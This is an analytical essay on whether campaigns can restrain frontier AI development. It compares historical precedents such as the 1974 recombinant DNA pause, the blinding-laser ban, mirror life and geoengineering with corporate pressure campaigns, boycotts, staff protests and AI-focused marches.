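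Independent experts could make the warnings more credible. In September 2026, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). A survey in November found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Opponents can no longer credibly say that only a fringe is worried, but they can still cite many researchers who disagree.

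The atomic scientists campaigned in 1945 despite disagreement among famous physicists. They opposed a particular bill and later supported another, and some of them moved to Washington to do so. Signing an open letter takes only a few minutes by comparison, and most signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" presumably went back to developing models.

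## Can opposition stop a technology before it has done harm?

In 1974 a group of biologists paused some of their own experiments for about seven months because they feared the results. "Pacing the Frontier" did not commit its signatories to stopping any of their own work. Other campaigns against technologies that had not yet hurt anyone have had mixed results. Diplomats banned blinding lasers in 1995 and the ban still holds, but nanotechnology spread despite calls for a moratorium.

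### Recombinant DNA

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. DNA joined from different organisms like this is called recombinant DNA. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments with genes from tumour viruses and on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

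The pause ended in February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules. Researchers could do most experiments but had to use stronger containment for the riskier ones. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines in 1976.

Scientists had settled all this largely among themselves, but in Cambridge, Massachusetts, residents demanded a say in 1976 when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments. Some of Harvard's own biologists opposed it. After two crowded hearings, the city council asked for a moratorium on the riskier work and appointed a board of residents, none of them experts in the subject, to study it. After months of questioning scientists, the board recommended early in 1977 that the research be allowed under somewhat stricter rules than the national ones. The council agreed, ending a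 halt that had also lasted about seven months. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

Both halts were short, and the research then went ahead. The Cambridge board is still good evidence that ordinary people can judge a technical question if they have time, access to experts on both sides and a real decision to make.

### Two weapons, one treaty

By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers from a distance. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the subject in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross brought together eye doctors, lawyers and weapons experts, and Human Rights Watch published details of American programmes in 1995. Both organisations asked for a ban on blinding as a method of war. The United States had resisted a ban but changed its policy that September. In October, countries added a ban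 to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms.

The ban covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, even if one of these blinds somebody by accident. Armies therefore gave up very little, and they had reason to fear a cheap weapon that an enemy could turn on their own troops. It also helped campaigners that everybody already knew what blindness was, even though the weapon was new.

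Since 2014, countries have used the same convention to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Opponents fear that such weapons will kill the wrong people and that nobody will be accountable. They want a treaty that prohibits some of these weapons and keeps humans in control of the rest. Stop Killer Robots (2025), the coalition leading the campaign, reports that 156 countries supported a United Nations resolution on the subject in 2025. By August 2026, over 70 countries had said they were ready to negotiate from an existing draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

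In November 2026 the convention's members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can stop an agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia for the failure to open formal negotiations. Activists say that armies in a few places have already used drones that can strike targets independently. If so, it is probably too late to act before any harm is done.

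Military value better explains why the campaign against blinding lasers won and the one against autonomous weapons hasn't, since the consensus rule applied to both. An autonomous drone keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, and one soldier can send out many of them. Blinding lasers offered no comparable advantage. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention, without the main military powers, as opponents of landmines did in 1997, but it wouldn't bind the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons.

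### How advocacy networks choose causes

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had to persuade other campaigners to care about the issue before they could ask governments for a ban. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter studied why networks of human rights and disarmament groups take up some problems and neglect others that seem just as serious. She ran focus groups with people who worked in these networks and followed several causes as their supporters tried to get them adopted.

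Carpenter found that a few central organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross, act as gatekeepers. Smaller groups follow their lead, and governments and journalists take a gatekeeper's interest in an issue as a sign that it is serious. Gatekeepers consider how bad a problem is, but also whether it fits their existing work, whether another organisation already handles it, who is proposing it and whether they could win. An issue can fail because it falls between two organisations' subjects, or because adopting it would embarrass a gatekeeper's partners. One of her cases was the campaign against circumcising infant boys, which human rights organisations mostly avoided.

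A small group of roboticists, philosophers and other academics had campaigned for limits on autonomous weapons since 2009 with little response. The weapons had no victims and sounded like science fiction. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a ban. A coalition launched within months, and diplomats were discussing the subject by 2014. The danger had hardly changed between 2009 and 2012, which supports Carpenter's argument, but ordinary drone strikes had become much more controversial over the same period.

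Her evidence is limited because people who turn down a cause may not know or admit why. An organisation that adopts an issue can also get it discussed without getting it settled, as twelve years of talks about autonomous weapons have shown. Still, AI campaigners might gain more from the support of one large human rights organisation or trade union than from thousands of extra signatures. They would have to offer it an issue that fits its existing work, and the risk of extinction fits the work of very few organisations.

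### Grey goo and mirror life

In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines might one day consume the living world, a scenario later called grey goo. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy urged researchers to give up the most dangerous kinds of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of molecules. The ETC Group, a campaign organisation, worried about a more immediate risk, that manufactured particles might be toxic. From 2002 it called for a moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials.

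No major government agreed to a general moratorium. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no case for one in 2004, although they advised keeping manufactured nanoparticles out of the environment as far as possible until scientists knew more. That year Drexler himself played down the risk of runaway machines. Companies kept putting nanomaterials into sunscreens, tyres and electronics. Campaigners won only smaller restrictions, such as a British ban on nanomaterials in certified organic products from 2008 and European labels on cosmetics from 2013. The word "nanotechnology" covered thousands of unrelated products, so a general halt would have stopped many that nobody was worried about.

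Mirror life also raises fears about something that copies itself, but scientists have responded very differently. Proteins and DNA normally occur in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes a December 2024 warning by 38 scientists that such bacteria might get past the defences of people, animals and plants. The scientists asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for attempts. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells themselves and gave up that work.

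Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reports that no research group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, and that experts think making one would take another 10 to 30 years. But few formal rules support this restraint. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people could misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises. The restraint is only two years old, and nobody has yet had a strong reason to abandon it.

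Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists who have warned about mirror life, thinks this debate is easier than most. He told Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. Chemists can therefore keep developing long-lasting drugs from mirror molecules. It is harder to decide where to stop, because a mirror ribosome, which assembles proteins, would help make such drugs but would also be a major step towards a living mirror cell. Oehm wants the limit set well before the point of danger, so that a small violation would not reach it.

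Experts don't all agree about the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist, points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses, and he expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI 2025) reported that he also wanted more discussion of how the immune system would respond. *Nuclear Before Trinity* (2026), an essay comparing mirror life with recombinant DNA, calls the risks of mirror life "well-characterized", which is too confident, since nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one. More usefully, the essay points out that scientists wanted to end their pause on recombinant DNA research because it promised enormous benefits, whereas they would lose little if nobody ever made a mirror bacterium.

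### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with particles sprayed into the stratosphere. Opponents fear that it would disrupt rainfall and give polluters an excuse to keep emitting. Temperatures could also jump if the spraying suddenly stopped.

Researchers at Harvard planned an experiment called SCoPEx, in which they would release a small amount of reflective material from a balloon and measure how it behaved. The first flight, planned for 2021 in Kiruna, northern Sweden, would only have tested equipment. In February that year, the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected along with Swedish environmental groups. The council wrote that there were "no acceptable reasons" for the project in Sweden or anywhere else, according to The Harvard Crimson. The project's advisory committee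 then put off the flight to consult people in Sweden, and the flight never took place. The team suspended work in August 2023, and in March 2024 Harvard announced the end of the experiment.

Opposition clearly stopped the Swedish flight, but its role in ending the project is less certain. The lead researcher, Frank Keutsch, said only that it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues" (*High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*, Scientific American). Harvard's wider research on solar geoengineering continued (Shaw and Stock, *An Update on SCoPEx*).

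The field has grown since then. A British government agency is giving £57 million to researchers, some of whom will run small outdoor experiments (Poulin, *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*). Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits", was still launching balloons of sulphur dioxide in February 2026. Another start-up, Stardust, has raised $60 million and planned to begin tests inside a modified aircraft in April 2026 (E&E News, *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*). SRM360's public tracker, *Outdoor Experiments*, lists the status of Stardust's outdoor work as "undisclosed".

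Campaigners stopped a university experiment that had an outside advisory committee, and companies that disclose much less are now doing some of the work. Nobody has shown that the cancellation caused this. But opposition to a technology may restrain its most open developers first, because they announce their plans and ask for comments.

Governments still haven't agreed on a policy on geoengineering. Countries in the UN biodiversity convention adopted a moratorium in 2010 and reaffirmed it in 2024, according to ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024), but it isn't legally binding and the United States doesn't belong to the convention. In May 2026 a UN Environment Programme working paper found that solar geoengineering was not currently viable but favoured more research under global oversight. Lawyers and scientists replied that international law requires countries not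 to develop it or test it outdoors, according to University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Iceland to discuss climate interventions, which Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) treats as a sign that the subject is becoming respectable.

### What separates restraint from failure?

The ratings in this table are rough judgments. "Substitutes" means other ways to get most of the benefit, and the last row describes a campaign whose result nobody knows yet.

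| Target | Expected profit | Military value | Developers | Easy to detect? | Substitutes | Do experts agree on the danger? | Scope of demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Low, then high | Low | Dozens | No | Few | Partly | Some experiments | Two seven-month halts, then rules |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Some | A few | Partly | Many | Mostly | One weapon | Ban since 1995 |
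| Nanotechnology | High | Some | Thousands | No | Few | No | Most of a field | No halt |
| Solar geoengineering | Low, rising | Unclear | A few | Large-scale use only | Some | Partly | One test, then a field | Test cancelled, field growing |
| Autonomous weapons | High | High | Many | No | Some | Partly | A class of weapons | No treaty after 12 years |
| Mirror life | Low | Low | None known | No | Many | Mostly | One kind of organism | None made, no formal ban |
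| Frontier AI | Very high | High | A few | Partly | Some | Partly | Most of a field | – |

Developers' expected profit is the explanation that best fits the results. Opponents won where developers stood to lose little money, and restrictions on recombinant DNA loosened in the late 1970s as companies began to see a market for drugs such as insulin. Narrow demands were also more successful than broad ones, perhaps because they cost developers less.

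How easily violations can be detected explains little about whether a pause holds. Researchers could have secretly broken the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, but hardly anyone wanted to. Inspections matter more when someone has a strong reason to cheat, as an army with a promising autonomous weapon does.

Six cases are too few to prove any of this. If a coin toss decided whether each feature was present in each case, a given feature would still match all six outcomes, in one direction or the other, one time in 32. The chance that at least one of the seven features would do so is 1 − (31/32)^7, or about 20 percent. The evidence is weaker still because anyone who rates these cases already knows how they ended. The features also tend to occur together. A technology with high military value usually attracts many developers, for example, so we can't tell from these cases which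 of the two matters.

### Why prevention is hard to credit

If a ban completely stops a technology before it has done harm, the absence of harm afterwards is not evidence that the ban was needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster within ten years. If everyone goes ahead and ten years pass without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 5 percent. If a ban stops everyone, there will be no disaster whether or not the technology is dangerous, so the chance stays at 10 percent.

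Campaigners and sceptics both tend to read too much into the fact that something didn't happen. Florida has banned geoengineering and claims that the law has stopped it, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* points out that nobody was doing any there. *Mirror Life*, a sceptical blog essay, argues from earlier scares that "the disasters never arrived, but the benefits did". That is a reasonable point about recombinant DNA, which thousands of laboratories have used for fifty years without causing a known epidemic, but it is not evidence about a technology that people gave up. The essay also leaves out disasters that did arrive, such as the diseases caused by asbestos.

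Voters seldom reward prevention either. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that Americans rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

Historians can credit a campaign with stopping an activity even if they can't tell whether the activity would have done harm. The evidence is best when a project had already started or had firm plans. The American military cancelled a laser programme in 1995, and some mirror-cell researchers dropped their own work. Harvard researchers had set a date and a launch site for a balloon flight in Sweden. For the same reason, campaigns that kept nuclear power out of a country are easier to assess if the government had already planned a reactor.

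### A halt on frontier AI, and narrower bans

A general halt on frontier AI most resembles the ban on autonomous weapons that campaigners have failed to win. It would cost developers a great deal, and governments fear that a rival would carry on. A halt's main advantage is that only a few companies can train the most advanced systems, and they need large data centres. Other governments can find these data centres, but that doesn't tell them what is running inside.

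The 1974 pause is a weaker precedent for halting AI than it first appears. The biologists were waiting for a conference and had to work out how to keep bacteria inside a laboratory, and most of them expected to resume work. A campaigner who wants AI companies to stop until somebody proves superintelligence safe is asking for a halt with no end date. The 1974 pause also ended after seven months, so it gives little support to campaigners who want a permanent ban.

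Narrower bans look more achievable, but a ban's scope matters less than how much developers would lose by it. Companies would lose almost nothing if AI were kept out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and both sides in a conflict would benefit. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision. A ban on AI systems that help people design pathogens would also leave most of the market unaffected. But companies would probably fight a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems almost as hard as a general halt, even though it sounds narrow, because they value that use so highly.

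The achievable bans would not address most of the danger that worries PauseAI, just as the ban on blinding lasers let armies keep nearly all their lasers. Oehm's point about where to draw a line also applies to a ban on superintelligence. If it is as dangerous as campaigners believe, the law would have to stop companies before they get close to building it. Biologists can at least argue about a specific structure, the mirror ribosome, but AI researchers have not agreed on an equivalent.

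## Does pressure on companies work when governments do not act?

If governments will not restrict an activity, campaigners can ask companies to restrict it themselves. A corporate campaign is organised pressure aimed at a company's sales, reputation, staff, investors or suppliers. Such campaigns have changed which eggs hotel chains buy and, over GM food, which ingredients European supermarkets use in their own-brand pies. Campaigns that persuaded a company to stop making its main product are much harder to find.

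### How campaigners got hens out of cages

In 2010 most American laying hens lived in wire cages that gave each bird less floor space than a sheet of typing paper. The Humane League, Mercy For Animals and other animal welfare groups went to restaurant chains, hotels and supermarkets, which buy eggs by the million, rather than trying to persuade millions of shoppers to pay more.

Campaigners against caged eggs chose companies with famous names for which eggs were a small expense. Such companies depend far more on their customers' goodwill than on cheap eggs, so bad publicity was the obvious threat. The campaigners asked them to buy only cage-free eggs by a stated date, which a purchasing manager could arrange. Friendlier groups, such as Compassion in World Farming, advised companies on how to do it, while others prepared petitions and protests in case a company refused. Some companies agreed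 at the first request. Campaigners then pressed for public progress reports so that people could see whether companies had kept their promises.

Between 2015 and 2018, almost all the largest American and European retailers, fast food chains and catering companies pledged to go cage-free. Lewis Bollard, who directed farm animal grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, counted about 3,000 new corporate policies on animal welfare in ten years. By 2023 nearly 1,000 companies had gone cage-free, which was 88 percent of those whose deadline had passed. Bollard isn't neutral, because his foundation paid for many of these campaigns, and the 88 percent excludes pledges due in 2025, which several large American grocers missed. Still, the share of American laying hens that were cage-free rose from about 6 percent in 2015 to around 40 percent in 2024, partly because of laws in California and other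 states.

Giving in was cheap for companies. Suppose a restaurant chain uses 20 million eggs a year and a cage-free egg costs it 5 cents more. Switching would cost $1 million a year, which its managers can easily work out. If they expect a campaign to cost more than that in lost sales, advertising and their own time, they will agree to switch.

### Protest and share prices

In 2007 Brayden King and Sarah Soule, who study organisations and social movements, tested whether investors react to protest. They collected *New York Times* reports, from 1962 to 1990, of 342 protests against listed American companies. For each company, they predicted the return on its shares from how the shares usually moved with the market, then measured how far the actual return differed.

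| Period around the protest | All 342 protests | The 274 with no other major company news |
|---|---|---|
| 26 days | −1.03% | −0.40% |
| 11 days | −0.49% | −0.24% |
| 2 days | −0.27% | −0.30% |

In the second set of results, the average fall over 26 days is less than half as large, though King and Soule call these results slightly smaller. The two-day figure hardly changes, so a loss of about 0.3 percent of a company's value is probably the safer estimate, or $30 million for a company worth $10 billion.

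Protests about labour or consumer issues lowered returns by roughly 4 and 5.5 percentage points more, respectively, than protests about other subjects. Each extra paragraph of newspaper coverage was associated with a further fall of 0.1 points. Neither the number of protesters nor an accompanying boycott made a clear difference. The finding on protester numbers might encourage small AI groups, although extinction is neither a labour nor a consumer issue.

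People tend to protest against a company when something has gone wrong there, so investors may be reacting to the underlying trouble rather than to the protest. The sample also leaves out every protest the newspaper did not cover. A fall in the share price also does not show that the company conceded anything to the protesters.

### Which boycotts win

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied whether companies conceded to boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of 144 companies, 53 (37 percent) conceded, according to a summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of coverage, especially if their reputation had already declined. An earlier fall in sales made no significant difference.

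*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) reports that "at least a quarter" of prominent boycotts win something. This is consistent with the earlier figure of 37 percent because it is a minimum drawn from several studies. The same paper covers 133 boycotts, and Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that the targets' shares fell by an average of 0.5 percent when activists announced a boycott and by 0.7 percent for each later day of national coverage. Few boycotts had many such days, as the average target got less than one further article in the six months after the first reports.

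Both samples include only boycotts that a national newspaper reported. If another 856 companies faced unreported boycotts and 5 percent of them gave in, the total would be 96 concessions among 1,000 companies, a little under 10 percent. King argues that unreported boycotts are of less theoretical interest because they have little chance of hurting anyone. That is reasonable for his purposes, but a group deciding whether to start a boycott can't know whether it will be reported.

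Concessions can also be small. The campaign against Toyota counts as a success because the company withdrew an offensive advertisement and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses. McDonnell and King found that boycotted companies often respond by publicizing their general good conduct, which protects their image without addressing the complaint. An AI company can easily do this by announcing a grant for safety research. Still, small first responses sometimes lead to wider reforms. In a study of 300 large companies described in Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change*, this was most likely at the companies that activists targeted most often.

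Shoppers themselves rarely do much damage. University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave with more* (2026) describes data on store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms. After bad news about a firm's social or environmental conduct, stores often lost less than one visit a day, and in almost every case visits were back to normal within six weeks. Most of that news came without an organised boycott, so the study may understate what a good campaign can do. A boycott can also bring out the other side. At one company in a political row, extra buying by supporters outweighed the boycott, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?*

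By 2017 King thought companies might do better to wait for a boycott to pass than to respond to it. He suggested in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* that activism against companies might be losing its effect, because people couldn't pay attention to any one controversy for long. If he is right, success rates from the 1990s overstate campaigners' chances today.

### Open and closed industries

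Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, argued that researchers had neglected the structure of the industries that activists target. An industry's economic, organisational and cultural features can make it open or closed to pressure. The egg trade is open to pressure for much the same reasons that British food retailing was open to the campaign against GM crops. Supermarkets care about their reputations and can tell their suppliers what to deliver.

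Frontier AI developers would have to give up more to meet a demand to stop training more capable models than supermarkets do when they stop selling caged eggs. A supermarket can still sell other eggs, but a developer would lose the product its investors have bet on and have nothing to sell in its place. Developers do seem open to pressure in other ways, because a few well-known companies do most of the work, they compete for the same customers and recruits, and some of their founders promised to put safety first.

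The German movement against genetic engineering put this kind of pressure on a core technology. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of the movement's effect on the country's drug companies, argues that familiar channels of influence, such as new regulations, can't fully explain what happened inside them. The outcome at one company, Hoechst, isn't encouraging for AI campaigners. In the 1980s the company planned to make human insulin near Frankfurt with genetically altered bacteria, but objections, lawsuits and permits delayed production until the late 1990s. Meanwhile, German patients used insulin that American and Danish companies had made with the same technology.

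### Would the egg method work on AI companies?

Jamie Harris, who has studied the histories of several social movements, argued in 2023 that pressuring AI companies was worth trying. He pointed out that similar pressure had worked elsewhere. Opponents of the death penalty disrupted the supply of drugs for lethal injections, and campaigners probably hastened Starbucks's move to Fair Trade coffee. He thought AI had expert institutes and a few protest groups but no organisation with full-time staff to keep pressing particular companies.

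A former Humane League campaigner replied that an egg buyer knows the maximum cost of a concession, whereas an AI developer that falls behind might lose everything. Harris answered that this fear gives campaigners power, because a company in a race will give up a lot to avoid even a short delay.

Whether pressure on a company works without government action depends on how much the demand would cost the company. Suppose each week of delay costs a developer $100 million, and campaigners can credibly threaten to delay it by two weeks. The developer should accept any demand that costs it less than $200 million, such as publishing its safety tests before each release. A six-month halt would cost about $2.6 billion, so the developer would endure the protests instead.

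In 2023, Harrison also doubted in *Go Mobilize* that corporate campaigns could stop AI development, for three reasons. Developers weren't working for short-term profit (OpenAI had lost $540 million the year before), AI had too many uses for a boycott to cover, and people who used it for free had no payments to withhold. The first reason is weaker now that developers rely on subscriptions and business contracts to help pay for computing. Harrison did think pressure might change how companies behave. One of his examples is YouTube, which changed its recommendations in 2019 after complaints that they were radicalising viewers.

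Harris admitted that drafting demands is a problem. An inspector can check whether a farm is "cage-free", but there is no comparable definition of "safe". Animal campaigners once faced a similar problem with fast-growing chickens, because nobody yet knew which slower-growing breeds were best. They got companies to promise to use whichever breeds an independent certifier approved once the research was finished. AI campaigners could ask for the same kind of promise about safety tests, if they could find a certifier that both sides trusted.

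### Staff

Researchers are probably the hardest people for an AI developer to replace. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. This showed how much power the employees had, though they used it to restore a chief executive rather than to slow AI development.

Google's staff won the best-known concession over military work. In March 2018 they learned that the company was helping the American military analyse drone video under a contract called Project Maven. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter of protest. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out work on weapons. But the project went on with other contractors, including Palantir, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to work on weapons.

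Later protests had less success. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract. Microsoft also dismissed protesters in 2025, but that September it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit. The *Guardian* had just reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, so the decision can't be credited to the staff protests alone.

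In each case, employees objected to one customer or one use. A halt to frontier development would threaten employees' jobs and the value of their shares, and a rival can easily hire those who resign over it.

### Customers

The largest customer boycott of an AI company so far, QuitGPT, began early in 2026. Its organisers first objected to a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political fund supporting President Trump. The boycott grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused terms that it feared would permit mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Organisers soon claimed 1.5 million participants. Even if all of them had left for good, ChatGPT would have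 lost less than 0.2 percent of its roughly 900 million weekly users.

Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and within days OpenAI made a real concession by adding a ban on deliberately using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. But it kept the contract, and some of its employees had also objected, so the boycott may not have been decisive. Many boycotters switched to Anthropic, whose Claude app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. A boycott like this can reward a company for better conduct, but it moves money from one frontier developer to another and does not slow the race between them.

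### Reputation

In 2025 PauseAI ran a campaign much more like the ones about eggs. Google had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to be open about its safety testing, including the role of outsiders. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and published a short one about three weeks later. On 30 June about 60 people held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's office in London, and in August 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its promise.

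Google insisted that it had kept its commitments. When it released Gemini 3 that November, it named several outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute. This was close to what PauseAI had wanted, but Google never credited the campaign, and other developers were already naming their testers. The campaign was still well designed, because Google had already made the promise and anyone could check whether it had kept it.

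The hunger strikes of September 2025 got far more attention relative to the number of people involved. Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for about a month. Michael Trazzi spent a week outside DeepMind's. He told Transformer that he had decided after a short PauseAI protest that companies respond to people who pressure them "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". He wanted DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, to say that the company would stop developing frontier models if the others did. Neither company agreed to anything. The following January, Hassabis told an interviewer in Davos that he thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined it. This was close to what Trazzi had asked for, but it did not commit DeepMind to anything.

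### Suppliers and investors

Drug makers could stop selling to execution chambers because those sales were worth almost nothing to them. The chip designer Nvidia earns most of its revenue from data centres, so ending those sales would mean giving up its main business. Cloud companies are in the same position, and several of them have also invested in the developers they supply.

Ordinary shareholders have little power over some of the largest developers. The founders of Google and Meta hold special shares that give them a majority of the votes, or close to it. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic bought shares because they expect rapid growth. They may worry about lawsuits or a scandal, which gives campaigners an argument for better testing but little argument for a halt.

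Pressure has been more effective where a public official could act on it. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end its non-profit parent's control over the business. Former employees and charities objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to stop the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

### Competitors and antitrust law

In the campaigns for cage-free eggs, each company's concession made the next one easier. Farmers built more cage-free barns, the price difference became less of a worry, and companies that held out looked worse beside their rivals. A pause on AI development has the opposite effect, because each developer that stops leaves more customers and researchers for those that continue. Anthropic gave this reason in 2026 for dropping its promise to pause.

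A company that promises to stop if everyone else does avoids the problem, because it gives up nothing until the others agree. But competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and anyone who suffers a loss from one can sue for three times the damage. Good intentions are not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price, although the society said that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

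On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). American courts require evidence of an agreement, and several executives expressing the same opinion is weak evidence of one. The evidence would be stronger if the companies had made similar changes to their plans at the same time. But even a weak case can make lawyers nervous about what executives say, including the conditional promises that Trazzi and others have been asking for.

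Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss safety, while Altman has said that safety work needn't wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts it questioned opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know which talks the government regards as lawful, but private customers could still sue.

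American law generally lets competitors lobby together, even for a law that would restrict their own trade. Campaigners could therefore ask each company to support a halt that binds all of them, so none would lose ground to its rivals. The demand would have to be specific, because a company can praise regulation in public while paying a trade association to oppose it. Campaigners could ask each company to endorse a named bill, publish its lobbying spending and stop funding groups that campaign against the bill. There is some reason to think this could work, because after boycotts American companies have tended to give less money to political campaigns, and politicians have returned a larger share of it.

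## What have campaigns about AI shown so far?

Asking companies to endorse a named bill works only if a legislator has introduced one. By September 2026, legislators in Washington and London had introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Some campaigners had marched for such laws and others had lobbied. Residents of many American towns were also fighting data centres, for their own reasons. These efforts are the most direct test so far of whether findings about older movements apply to AI.

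| | Marches about extinction risk | ControlAI's briefings | Opposition to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About two dozen to a few hundred people each | About three staff in Britain, 125 legislators signed up by May 2026 | 41 local ballot measures on one day |
| Demand | A slowdown or pause | Binding rules, then a ban on superintelligence | No data centre here, or strict limits |
| Target | AI companies and governments | Individual legislators | Councils and local voters |
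| Result | News coverage | Signatures, debates and a bill the government opposes | Restrictions in 40 of the 41 votes |
| Evidence that the campaign caused it | Good for coverage, none for policy | Good for signatures, weak for policy | Good for local bans, weak for any effect on frontier AI |

### Marches in London and San Francisco

At the end of February 2026, protesters marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind in Britain's largest AI protest up to then. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimate of 300 people at the march's peak. Pull the Plug, which organised the march with PauseAI, counted 500 over the whole day, including an assembly afterwards. Both figures can be right because people came and went, but the lower one better reflects the size of the march. It is about five times the turnout at PauseAI's mock trial of DeepMind eight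 months earlier.

The growth came partly from working with other campaigns. Pull the Plug, whose founders include a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. Many marchers talked about data centres and water, and a group coordinating protests against data centres that weekend supported the event. Three picture-book makers came because AI companies were using their work. One speaker talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Nobody knows how many people would have come if the event had been only about the risk of extinction.

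Da Rui and Fournes write that, at the closing assembly, people who had come because of present harms came to agree on the demand for a pause. Someone who attended disputes this, saying that people at each table listed their worries, nobody seemed to change their mind, and the organisers had agreed to demand a pause before the march began. This account fits PauseAI's experience with artists, who also didn't come to care about extinction just because PauseAI had reached them.

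In San Francisco, the March 2026 protest drew at most a couple of hundred people. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reports that "hundreds" marched between the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July. But *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports only about two dozen people at the 17 September rally. A newspaper report quoted by Eastman says "a few dozen" came, and that they then went to City Hall to ask local officials to declare an emergency over AI. City officials have little power over how companies train their models.

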